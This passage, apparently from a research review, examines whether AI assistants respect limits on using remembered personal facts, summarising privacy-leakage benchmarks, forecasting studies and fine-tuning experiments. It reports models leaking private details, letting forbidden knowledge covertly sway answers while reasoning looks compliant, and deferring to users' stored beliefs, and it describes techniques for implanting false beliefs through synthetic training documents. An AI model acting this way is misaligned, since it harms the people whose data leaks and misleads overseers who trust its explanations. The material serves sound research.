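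Purpose IR could have stopped the contamination in the chair example at the first step. A request to order a chair might leave only "ergonomic chair ordered" in memory, so the assistant would have no note about the employee's back to summarise. But if the record did keep "needs back support", the design would not check why it was there when a later task began. The software also removes information about sources from the new record, which protects privacy because a source can reveal a lot. However, an insurer would need the source to judge the claim and avoid counting it twice. McCarthy mentions that truth maintenance systems usually keep pedigrees in a separate database. A company could do the same and give access to the software that checks permissions, but not to the model.

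### Filtering memory before the model reads it

Other systems leave the stored notes unchanged and control which ones reach the model or how they are arranged. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the mildest version of this approach. Many assistants paste everything they remember about a user into the model's input as one long list. Hannoon and colleagues had a language model sort the memories under headings such as health, employment and finance, without removing any. They then counted how often a memory from one part of a user's life affected seven models' answers about another.

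Sorting memories under eleven fixed headings reduced this leakage by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and letting the sorting model add its own headings reduced it by 8.8. With the added headings, the models also used helpful memories slightly more often. But the improvement was modest, and sorting made almost no difference to how often the models agreed with a user's mistaken beliefs stored in memory. Users in the test had at most about 16 memories on average, far fewer than an assistant might collect in a year.

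A stricter filter gave the models only memories that closely resembled the question. Leakage fell from 56.2% to 24.4%, but the models failed to use helpful memories well in 71.3% of cases, up from 23.3%. The test favours such a filter in one respect, because the unwanted memories came from areas of life unrelated to the question. The employee's back trouble is closely related to a job that involves lifting, so such a filter would probably select it for the warehouse ranking.

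*Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) describes software that selects memories by permission instead of relevance. Each memory has a tag listing the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. Before the software assembles the model's input, it checks who will see the answer, and it includes a memory only if the tag lists all of those people. When the software can't tell who is present, it includes only public information.

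Suppose the employee mentions her back in a chat with the assistant and a furniture officer. The assistant can use the remark the next time it talks to either of them, even in another app, but not in a group chat that includes the warehouse manager. The rule also limits the damage from false information planted in the assistant's memory, because a planted note can reach only people who were present when it was recorded.

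In 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the model's input. Liu points out that this is by design, because the software excludes such facts before the model runs. The test checks that the software applies the rule correctly, but gives little evidence of how well the rule would suit a real office.

This system also has trouble with summaries, because one of its databases contains summaries that combine facts from several conversations without recording which conversation each fact came from. The software cannot check them fact by fact, so it withholds them from everyone except the assistant's owner. If the profile reading "has a back problem" were one of these summaries, the furniture officer and the manager would both lose access to it.

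Liu's tags record a fact's audience but not the purpose it may be used for. Like Nissenbaum's theory, they work poorly for a manager who both approves chairs and ranks staff, because he was present when the employee made her request and is therefore already in the audience. The owner can see everything, so the tags also don't restrict anyone whom a company's own assistant treats as the owner. Adding a list of purposes to each tag would be easy, but the software would then have to infer the purpose of each new request from what the manager types, whereas it can usually read the participants from the chat system.

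## Do language models keep facts to the purpose they were given for?

Software can keep some notes away from a language model, but an assistant often has to read a note for one task and ignore it in another. Once the employee's back trouble is in the model's input, the limit holds only if the model follows it. The model can fail by disclosure, if it tells the warehouse manager about her back, or by influence, if it ranks her lower without saying why. Researchers have mostly measured disclosure, because they can find it by reading the output, while to detect influence they have to compare outputs with and without the fact.

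### What assistants write down

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of them without being asked. Of the entries, 28% contained personal data as defined by the GDPR, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. Most entries (84%) closely reflected what the user had said.

Assistants also store what they infer. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) counted the inferred attributes that twelve models stored about two invented users over eight rounds. GPT-5.5 added about 15 per round and removed almost none, so it held 125 by the last round. GPT-5.4-nano stayed at around 15 because it replaced most of its entries each round. Two users are too few for precise figures, but the models clearly differ in how much they keep.

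A short note can also omit the limits on what someone said. *The Memory Trap* (2026) examined the notes that models wrote after a user gave them permission to do something. Between 69% and 94% of the notes by Claude models recorded the permission as a standing rule, compared with 15% of those by GPT-5.6. But when a user told GPT-5.6 to "prioritize speed here", only 22% of its notes tied this priority to the task in question. With such a note in memory, it took unsafe actions more often in all four comparisons, for example in 30% of cases instead of 18%. When the researchers gave it a transcript of the same session, which still contained the word "here", the rate stayed close to the rate with no memory.

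Taheri, Tazike and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled Americans whose situation resembles the chair example. Participants usually told assistants what they needed, not what condition they had, and were glad not to repeat themselves. But they also found information about their disability turning up where it did not belong. Taheri, who uses a wheelchair, had seen an assistant put a stored fact about her typing speed into unrelated emails. Participants wanted to know where a fact came from and to control where it applied, how long the assistant kept it and who could see it. A scope tag could record much of this.

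### A bonus in the emergency room

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) used Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity to test what language models disclose. The study invented ten users, each with about 147 stored facts on subjects such as health, money, legal trouble and relationships. For each user, models wrote messages for about 46 tasks, such as applying to a bank for a loan. The same fact could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another. High blood pressure, for instance, belongs in a request for a medical check-up but not in a letter to a financial adviser.

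GPT-5 judged which facts belonged in each message. It answered as three kinds of people, who cared about privacy a great deal, moderately or hardly at all, and the researchers scored only the facts on which all three agreed. An average message had about 7 facts to include and 84 to leave out. The researchers gave each model all the user's facts and had it write every message five times.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
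|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

In the middle column, a fact counts as leaked if it appeared in even one message where it did not belong, across all tasks and all five attempts, so the figures are not the share of messages that contained a leak. For GPT-5, the figure was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25% once it had written every message five times. The cumulative figure still matters to someone who uses an assistant for years, because a recipient can't unlearn a leaked fact.

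Some leaks were bizarre. One message to an emergency room mentioned a withheld $3,500 bonus, and another gave a company's benefits coordinator the case number of the user's divorce. More often, GPT-5 chose the right subject but included too much detail. Writing to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the necessary financial facts but leaked 14% of the unnecessary ones. This kind of mistake is harder to prevent by sorting memories into subjects.

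When Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to include only the absolute minimum, it leaked less but also left out more of what the recipient needed. A version of Qwen-3 that reasons before it answers leaked less than the ordinary version while including about as many necessary facts.

GPT-5's score may make it look better than it is, since it also set the labels. The scoring also missed hints, because it counted only facts that a message stated in full. Hannoon and colleagues point out that many of the memories make sense only when read together, and that much of the published data lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. But *CI-Work*, a separate test by Fu, Qin and colleagues, also found frequent leaks. Workplace agents that searched a company's internal information to carry out tasks had violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9%.

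### Memories in unrelated conversations

An assistant can also misuse a memory when it is talking only to the user. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a short list of memories and a question about an unrelated part of the user's life. Another language model scored how much the memories had inappropriately affected each answer, whether by being disclosed or by visibly influencing it. Each model answered every question three times and failed the case if any of the three answers was bad.

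The median failure rate across the 200 cases was 53%. GPT-5.2 failed 4% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 18%, Gemini 3 Pro 60%, Grok 4 86%, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B 91%. These figures overstate how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find cases that made models fail. But the models were reacting to particular memories, since failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12 when the researchers paired each question with another user's memories.

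A model could pass this test by ignoring its memory, so the researchers added 100 cases in which a memory was useful. GPT-4o had failed only 13% of the unrelated cases, but it failed to make full use of the helpful memories in 53% of the added cases. Claude Opus 4.5 failed only 2% of the added cases. Its results suggest that a model can use memories well without using them everywhere, although in *CIMemories* the models that revealed less were often less useful.

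Hannoon and colleagues also found that filtering memories was a cruder remedy. When the software passed on only memories that closely resembled the question, no unrelated cases failed, but the models missed helpful memories in 97% of the cases that needed them. When a language model chose the memories instead, failures fell from 50% to 31%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27%.

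### An appointment nobody mentioned

A model can also reveal something the user never told it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment, mentions a booking code in another session, and later shares a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. Each record reveals little alone, but together they show where she is going, when and why. If she then asks for a packing list, the assistant might mention the counselling, even though it doesn't need to for the list.

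Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, built a test called MemJoin from 288 invented cases like this. They ran six memory systems with the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and told it not to volunteer private facts that the task did not need. They counted a secret as revealed only if at least two of three answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date. The model still revealed the whole secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. It did so in 22.9% of cases when given the full text of the earlier conversations, and never when given no history. Six other open models also revealed secrets with every memory system. All seven models were fairly small, with 3 to 31 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the leading models.

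In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the names and codes that connected the records with separate labels. The service, place and date were still readable, but disclosures fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with one memory system and from 16.4% to 7.7% with another. The change made the model less helpful on tasks that needed those connections. Using a second model, with information about what each task permitted, to edit the answers before anyone saw them removed nearly all the disclosures and reduced helpfulness less.

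Scope tags on the separate records might not prevent such disclosures. Suppose the date, the code and the directory entry may each be used for travel planning. If a conclusion inherits the purposes its premises share, then a conclusion drawn from all three may be used for travel planning too. Someone would have to restrict the combination, but nobody knows what the other records will be when the assistant saves the first one.

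*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that agents with memory committed more violations than agents without it, and that the rate rose as they accumulated more memory. Changing the order of the earlier sessions did not remove the effect, which suggests that the accumulated content caused it.

### Forecasting the past

The best evidence on influence comes from forecasting. Testing how well models predict future events can take months or years, because researchers have to wait for the outcomes. A faster method is to ask about an event that has already happened and tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can ignore that knowledge.

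Li and colleagues gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only information available before January 2023. The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and two open models from OpenAI. Some of the questions had been settled before any model's training data ended, so the answers were probably in that data. The rest had been settled after all the training data ended, so the answers could not have been in it.

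Li and colleagues scored each forecast with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. If the models had made no use of the information they were told to ignore, they would have scored about the same on both sets of questions. Without the instruction, they did far better on the older set. The instruction closed 48% of this gap. It worked best for business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst for politics and international affairs, where it closed 33%. The researchers suggest that heavily reported events are harder for a model to ignore.

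Some breaches were obvious. Asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that it was certain and cited votes in the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that took place after the cut-off date. Such breaches were rare. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, about 98% of the written reasoning did not mention anything after the cut-off date, but the gap remained.

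Models trained to reason wrote slightly cleaner explanations but had a larger gap, 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the others. Li and colleagues think, though they did not test this, that training may reward a model both for reasoning that looks compliant and for correct answers, which would encourage it to justify an answer it already knows.

The newer questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues checked early forecasts by people on Metaculus, who could not have known the answers to either set. Their scores were almost the same, 0.232 for the older questions and 0.243 for the newer ones. The researchers also compared two models on questions settled in the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September, while DeepSeek-V3.2's ran to about the end of the year. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204. On questions settled after both models' training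 data ended, DeepSeek did slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21, so it was not the better forecaster in general. This comparison involves only two models, but the difficulty of the questions does not easily explain the result.

The result resembles the experiments in which mock jurors only partly disregarded an illegal recording. It also limits what anyone can learn from a model's explanation. The note about the employee's back may have affected her place in the warehouse ranking even if the manager finds no mention of it in the assistant's reasoning.

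### The violin in the story

The models in the forecasting study had learned the restricted facts in training. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) put the restricted fact in the model's instructions, where an assistant's memories usually go. Holtzman and West gave a model a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. The same model then read two stories and guessed which one came from a writer who had been given that word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

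No story contained its secret word, but some hinted at it. Given the word "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a slender stringed instrument and a bow, and given "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbed a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The table shows how often the guesses were right under the ordinary instruction and under a stricter one to avoid every theme or image associated with the word.

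| Model | Told not to hint at the word | Told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

A result well below 50% is also a sign of influence. Under the stricter instruction, most models wrote stories so unlike the secret word that the guesser regularly chose the other word. With "patience" as its word, Opus wrote about a man who smashed plates and drove too fast. Anyone who knew about the instruction could reverse the guesses and do much better than chance. The stricter instruction did make the word very hard to name without options to choose from, so it offers some protection against a casual reader.

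The effect depended on how much freedom the task allowed. When the researchers asked for a short joke, the guesses were no better than chance, mostly because the models told the same few jokes whatever the word was. Opus used one joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. Five-paragraph essays also didn't reveal the word, except with Llama. A story requires many choices of setting, character and imagery, and the word can affect any of them.

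Single words in short stories are very different from personnel records, but an assistant that drafts a reference or a performance review also makes many small choices. Knowing about the employee's back problem could affect which of her strengths it mentions. A form with fixed questions would leave less room for this.

### GPT-5 as a judge

One study seems to suggest the opposite. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to 61 American federal judges. A passenger was badly hurt in a car accident, and the judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas capped her damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska allowed the full $750,000. Some versions made the passenger more sympathetic and others the driver, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer. These details had no bearing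 on which state's law applied.

GPT-5 decided each of the eight versions 25 times and chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs. The human judges chose correctly 52% of the time. Sympathy for one side did not noticeably affect the judges either, but they seem to have disliked the cap, which they applied in 31% of cases although the law called for it in 46%. Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time, while the older GPT-4o avoided the cap somewhat, as the judges did.

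GPT-5 had an easier task here than the models in the forecasting study. A legal rule determined the answer, and the permitted facts were enough to apply it. The parties' characters had no bearing on which state was correct, so considering them could not help a model that applied the rule. In the forecasting study, the forbidden knowledge was the answer itself, and the permitted facts could not lead to an equally good one. The warehouse ranking is more like the forecasting study, because a bad back does affect how well someone can lift boxes. People also find it easier to disregard a fact when they can reach a sound decision without it.

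Posner and Saran also never told GPT-5 to disregard anything, and none of these studies gave a model the kind of limiting instruction jurors hear. Researchers could test such an instruction directly by telling a model to consider a defendant's old conviction only in judging whether he was truthful, then comparing its verdicts with those it reached when it wasn't told of the conviction. The experiment would be easy to run, since a model can decide the same case hundreds of times and, unlike a juror, start afresh each time.

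### Weak evidence

Most of these tests check whether a model uses a fact, presumed true, where it does not have permission to. This is separate from whether models respect evidential limits, since a model that never disclosed anything improperly could still treat an unchecked remark as proof.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, studied how the quality of evidence affects a model's confidence. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o science, trivia and arithmetic questions with different kinds of supporting text, and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. For the science questions, they also varied how trustworthy the evidence was, for example by attributing it to an authoritative source or an anonymous online post. The models reported higher confidence when the evidence was more reliable, but were not always more accurate. Better evidence did not reliably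 raise confidence when the researchers measured it by the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer.

Some of the texts reached the right answer by luck, through a guess or a vague memory. On science questions, these texts raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 88%, so the model was clearly using them. Its stated confidence hardly changed, from 0.93 with no evidence to 0.90, while sound evidence raised it to 0.99. Kim and colleagues conclude that models handle unreliable evidence badly. The stated confidence figures suggest a smaller problem, because a model should be less confident after reading a guess than a good explanation. But two other measures of confidence rose somewhat after the lucky guesses, much as they did after sound evidence. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better.

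*PersistBench* more recently tested one kind of weak support, the user's own opinion. A note that a user believes something is good evidence about the user, but it may be very poor evidence about whether the belief is true. In another 200 cases, Pulipaka and colleagues stored a user's beliefs or claims to expertise in memory, then asked a neutral question that called for an objective answer. The median failure rate was about 98%. Even GPT-5.2, which did best, gave at least one answer that deferred to the user in 59% of cases. Here too, the researchers had searched for difficult cases.

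Neither study varied the stakes, so they tested the models' credence but not what the models would accept for a particular decision. To test that, a researcher could give a model the unchecked note about the employee's back and ask it to order her a chair, then to decide her disability claim. A model that adjusted its standard to the decision would order the chair without further evidence but ask for a doctor's letter before deciding the claim. A model that asked for the letter both times, or neither time, would be applying the same standard to both decisions.

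## Can models be trained to respect limits on use?

The models that leaked bonuses and "forecast" the past had not been specifically trained to follow the instructions they were given. Developers can often improve how well a model follows such instructions by *fine-tuning* it, or training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

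What a model could learn to do with a scope tag depends on where the tag is. Suppose the company fine-tunes its assistant on old personnel records, each beginning with a tag that states its permitted uses. The model reads the tag only during training. Afterwards, the record's content may remain in the weights, but when the employee's name comes up, the tag is not in the *prompt*, the text that the model receives when someone uses it. If the company instead keeps the record in the assistant's memory, the software can put the record and its tag in the prompt together, so the model can read the tag every time it reads the record.

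### Random strings as tags

An early experiment found that a tag on training documents can change how much a model relies on them. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with meaningless aliases, so the model had to work out from other text whom each alias stood for.

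In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about the aliases, mixed with short definitions. Each definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag was one of two random six-character strings. Definitions with one tag were always right, and those with the other were always wrong. If a right definition said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen".

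The second stage contained only definitions, for new aliases and new people. All of them were correct, whichever tag they had, but no questions and answers showed this. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. It answered more accurately when the definition had the tag that had been reliable in the first stage.

The tags were random strings, and the researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with new ones, so the difference must have come from the first stage. The model learned to predict the words of both kinds of definition equally well, but the tag seems to have affected how much it used a definition to answer questions. This is close to the difference between storing a claim and accepting it.

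The effect was small, though it grew with model size. But when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable one, and they could not explain why. The tags marked only how reliable a definition was, and that applied to every question. A purpose limit would require the model to use the same definition for some questions and not for others.

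### Cakes at 450 degrees

Later work on false claims is less encouraging about labels in training data. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied how deeply researchers can implant a false fact in a model. In the method that worked best, one language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true, and the researchers fine-tune another model on them. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is about 350°F. After training on 40,000 such documents, a 70-billion-parameter model used the higher temperature in related tasks that did not ask about it directly.

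In an experiment reported in an appendix, Slocum and colleagues put a disclaimer at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. Both versions weakened the effect for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, but made little or no difference for more plausible ones. The models could understand the disclaimers, since they easily identified the documents as untrustworthy when asked. Changing the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents had no strong effect.

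*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) also found that fine-tuning a model on documents that flag a claim as false can make the model treat it as true. One of the false claims tested was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres in 2024. According to a news report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the effect persisted when the documents were labelled as fiction or attributed to a debunked conspiracy website. Naming the real winner helped more, but the models still accepted the false claims 39.9% of the time on average.

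Something similar may happen with retracted scientific papers. In an online discussion of *Negation Neglect*, one of the researchers described rough early tests in which models repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about its subject, but identified it as retracted when asked about the paper itself. The tests are hard to interpret, partly because the training data may also have included copies of the paper from before the retraction.

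The random tags may have worked better than plain English disclaimers because they helped the model make predictions. In the first stage of that experiment, relying on a definition with the wrong tag led to wrong answers. Ignoring the disclaimers in the cake documents had no similar effect, because the easiest way to predict the rest of an article about baking at 450 degrees is to assume that 450 is correct, whatever its first line says. If this explanation is right, the company could not just add "for choosing furniture only" to its training records. It would also need training examples in which using a record for another purpose led to a wrong prediction.

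Slocum and colleagues did find one instruction that kept a model from adopting the claims it was trained on. They fine-tuned the model on conversations that each began with a statement that certain facts were false and an instruction to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction, the model answered from its original knowledge. It had apparently learned to use the false facts only when the instruction was in the prompt. The same approach was less effective with ordinary documents.

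### Apple, founded in 1995

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to produce this kind of switch for any fact, including facts the model had never seen in training. They wanted to make models act on false facts so that researchers could test how the models would behave if those facts were true. The older method requires another round of fine-tuning for each new set of facts.

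The researchers started with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and generated documents about thousands of invented facts. Each training example began with a marked field stating one fact, followed by a document that took the fact for granted. The model learned to predict the document but not the field. The researchers also included ordinary requests with no field, an empty field or an unrelated fact. For these, they trained the model to answer as it would have before this training, so that it would leave irrelevant facts out.

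They then put new false facts in the field. One was that Bill Gates had founded Apple in 1995, and the model calculated that Apple was 28 years old in 2023 without mentioning where the date came from. Sutradhar and Roger call the share of answers that rely on the fact without citing the prompt the *belief rate*. On simple questions, it was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Most of the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, but the rate also rose on false claims from two public datasets, though to a lower level.

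The training did limited damage to the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. The researchers asked the models whether people, places and things were real or fictional, then subtracted the average probability of "real" for the invented ones from the average for the real ones. A perfect score is 1. The original model scored 0.938, and the new one scored 0.842. Models that had each learned a single false fact by the older method averaged 0.620, mainly because they accepted more invented things as real.

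These results show that training can make acceptance depend on context. The test fact is not in the weights, so the same model can calculate with 1995 when the field contains that date and with the true date when it doesn't. Bratman's builder similarly used one figure for her budget and another for her bet. Training also seems to change how the model processes the fact, as well as how it answers. Sutradhar and Roger used a method that translates a model's internal activity into words, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words were common when the original model read a false fact in the field. In the trained model, they were almost as rare for false facts as for true ones. The trained model still gave way under pressure more often than models trained on a single fact.

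But the experiment does not show that a model can refrain from using a fact it has been given. It switches acceptance off by removing the fact from the prompt, and a model can't use a fact that is in neither its prompt nor its weights. For the warehouse ranking, the model would have to read that the employee has back trouble and then rank her as if it did not know. The closest training examples are requests with an unrelated fact in the field, but an unrelated fact is much easier to ignore than back trouble when choosing someone to lift boxes.

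The target behaviour also conflicts with the aim of a scope tag in one respect. Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as a failure if it said that the fact came from the prompt, but an insurer would want to know that. After training, a larger, 27-billion-parameter version of the model acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its answers did so without citing the prompt. That makes it less suitable for their purpose but probably more suitable for a benefits office.

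### A reward for leaving things out

In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and several universities trained models more directly to share information only where appropriate. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries several answers to a request and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They based the scores on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity.

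Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, describes the design in detail. GPT-4 invented 729 situations in which an assistant had to write a message for someone. Each situation mixed details that the task required with details that the assistant should withhold, and did not label them for the model being trained. The model first had to reason about whether sharing each detail was appropriate, then write the message. A program searched the message for keywords and calculated

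reward = share of required keywords included − share of restricted keywords included.

Suppose a message to a clinic requires four details, and two others are restricted. A message with three required details and one restricted detail earns a reward of 3/4 − 1/2 = 0.25. Removing the restricted detail raises the reward to 0.75. An empty message earns 0, so a model can't do well just by saying nothing.

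The training worked on all six models in the main test. The table shows results for three of them on new situations from the same generator.

| Model | Left out everything restricted | Included everything required | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 46.9% | 62.5% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 75.0% | 67.2% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-7B, before | 38.8% | 67.3% | 24.5% |
| Mistral-7B, after | 89.1% | 82.8% | 73.4% |
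| Qwen2.5-14B, before | 51.6% | 67.2% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after | 78.1% | 64.1% | 50.0% |

Some of the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, the outside benchmark of agents' actions on which Purpose IR did less well. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports that the share of actions with a leak fell from 50.3% to 33.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, with no loss of helpfulness. Prompting the untrained model to reason about each detail lowered the share only to 44.8%. Llama-3.1-8B, which leaked much less to begin with, did not improve overall.

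Stronger models may need less training. Microsoft also tested a prompt that makes a model list each flow of information, decide whether to allow it and then write the message. This reduced GPT-4o's leak rate on the same benchmark from 33.1% to 8.3% without retraining.

The program checks only whether certain words appear in the final message, so the reward measures disclosure. If the assistant ranked the warehouse staff and returned a list of names, the list would contain no restricted keywords and would earn the same reward whether or not the employee's back trouble had moved her to the bottom. The model could also learn to replace "back trouble" with a hint that the keyword search misses. Lan calls the reward simple and easy to audit but coarse, and suggests that a trained judge might do better with enough good data. Even a very good judge of messages would have trouble telling from a single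 ranking whether the back trouble had influenced it.

### Swapping the labels

*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) measured how labels on sources influenced fact-checking models. The models received a claim, some evidence and a label for each source, such as "high" or "low" trust. They had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient, then state their confidence and whether they needed to search for more evidence. The researchers' rule allowed the labels to affect the confidence and the decision to search, but not the verdict.

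This is much like a limiting instruction to a jury. To test compliance, the researchers swapped the high and low labels without changing the wording of the evidence, so any difference in the output must have come from the labels.

The models handled the permitted uses well. In 49 of 50 comparisons, they became less confident when the labels got worse and more confident when the labels improved, and their requests for further searches were just as consistent. This is good evidence that models can respond to a tag describing a source's quality. But swapping the labels also changed 4% to 23% of Qwen3 models' confident verdicts. In one case, giving a Facebook page a better label turned a confident "supports" into a confident "refutes".

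Not everyone would accept the rule, because a fact-checker could reasonably decline to give a verdict when all its sources are poor. Most of the changes were to or from "insufficient", so Su and colleagues separately counted reversals between "supports" and "refutes". These made up 13% to 40% of the changes in their main test.

Writing the rule into the prompt did not help. The rate of changed verdicts rose in 14 of 15 comparisons, though largely because the same prompt advised models to search further when they had only low-trust evidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning for accuracy raised the rate in the 8-billion-parameter model from 10.5% to 15.0%, even though the reward did not refer to the labels.

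Su and colleagues then trained models on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and gave both versions the same correct verdict. In a model with 4 billion parameters, this reduced verdict changes by 7% to 35% in four of six settings, without reducing accuracy. The reduction came from fewer changes to and from "insufficient", while reversals did not become rarer. They detected no benefit in the larger model.

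### Three thousand office tasks

Even if training teaches a model to respect limits, later training can weaken that behavior. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 3,000 ordinary requests to an office assistant, such as scheduling a meeting or finding a document. They wrote two equally useful answers to each request. In one, the assistant asked permission before searching emails or files, while in the other it decided for itself what was relevant and used it. Neither set of answers contained an explicit privacy violation.

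The researchers trained one copy of each model on the cautious answers and another on the independent ones, then tested both on PrivacyLens, where the models had to choose the appropriate option in each scenario. After training on the independent answers, accuracy fell by an average of 70.2% relative to the original models, so a score of 90% would drop to about 27%. After training on the cautious answers, it fell by less than 1.5%. On *CIMemories*, the test that produced the message about the bonus, the average relative fall was 15%.

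The independent answers taught the models to use personal information without asking, so some loss of caution is not surprising. Data without that lesson had a similar but weaker effect, which is more surprising. Fine-tuning two models on sympathetic conversations reduced their PrivacyLens accuracy by 20% to 24%, and fine-tuning them on customer support conversations reduced it by 17% to 19%. Fine-tuning on school maths problems had almost no effect.

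Standard tests would have missed the change. After training on the sympathetic or customer support conversations, the models' scores on a test of harmful requests changed by at most 2%, and their scores on general knowledge tests stayed the same or improved. A company that fine-tuned its assistant on its own support chats might conclude from such tests that nothing had gone wrong. Software that withholds a note from the model would still work after fine-tuning, because it doesn't depend on the model's weights.

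### A control that never saw the fact

To show that a model has learned to respect limits on use, researchers would have to compare its output with that of a model that never saw the restricted fact. If the fact is in the prompt, they can run the same model with and without it, for example by producing the warehouse ranking with and without the note about the employee's back. If a tag limits the note to decisions about furniture, and the tag works, the employee should rank about the same both times.

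The comparison has to look for changes in either direction, because the note would still have influenced the result if a model ranked the employee unusually high to avoid penalising her. The storytelling models similarly gave away a secret word by avoiding it too thoroughly.

The fact must also be useful for the forbidden task, or ignoring it would prove little. The same model must use the note when someone asks for a footrest, since a model that ignored all notes would also pass the ranking test. The tags, purposes and facts in the test should be new to the model, like the new facts that Sutradhar and Roger put in their field. Otherwise the model may only have learned to ignore back trouble in tasks about warehouses.

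Detecting a small effect takes many runs. Suppose the employee makes the shortlist half the time without the note. Researchers need about 400 runs with the note and 400 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall to 45%, they need about 1,600 of each. Many runs of one case show only how the model treats that case, so the test should also include many different employees and kinds of note.

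Facts stored in a model's weights are harder to test, because nobody can remove one for a single run. Researchers could invent a large set of personnel records, divide it at random and train two copies of a model, each on one half. Each copy would be the control for the records it had not seen. With enough records, chance differences between the two copies would matter less.

The researchers should not use the model's own explanation as evidence that it ignored the fact, especially if they have trained it to give acceptable explanations. Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded their model for acting on the fact without mentioning its source. They warn that this may have taught the model to stop mentioning the source without changing how strongly it believed the fact. Similarly, rewarding a model for never citing a restricted note could stop it from mentioning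 the note while the note still affects the ranking. The researchers would also need to repeat the whole comparison after ordinary fine-tuning on data such as customer support chats.

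## Should AI systems tag beliefs with purpose and standard?

A model can follow a scope tag only if someone has written one, and today's assistants mostly store notes without tags. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with persistent memory, includes a small pilot showing that current memory software leaves out some of the fields that oversight would need.

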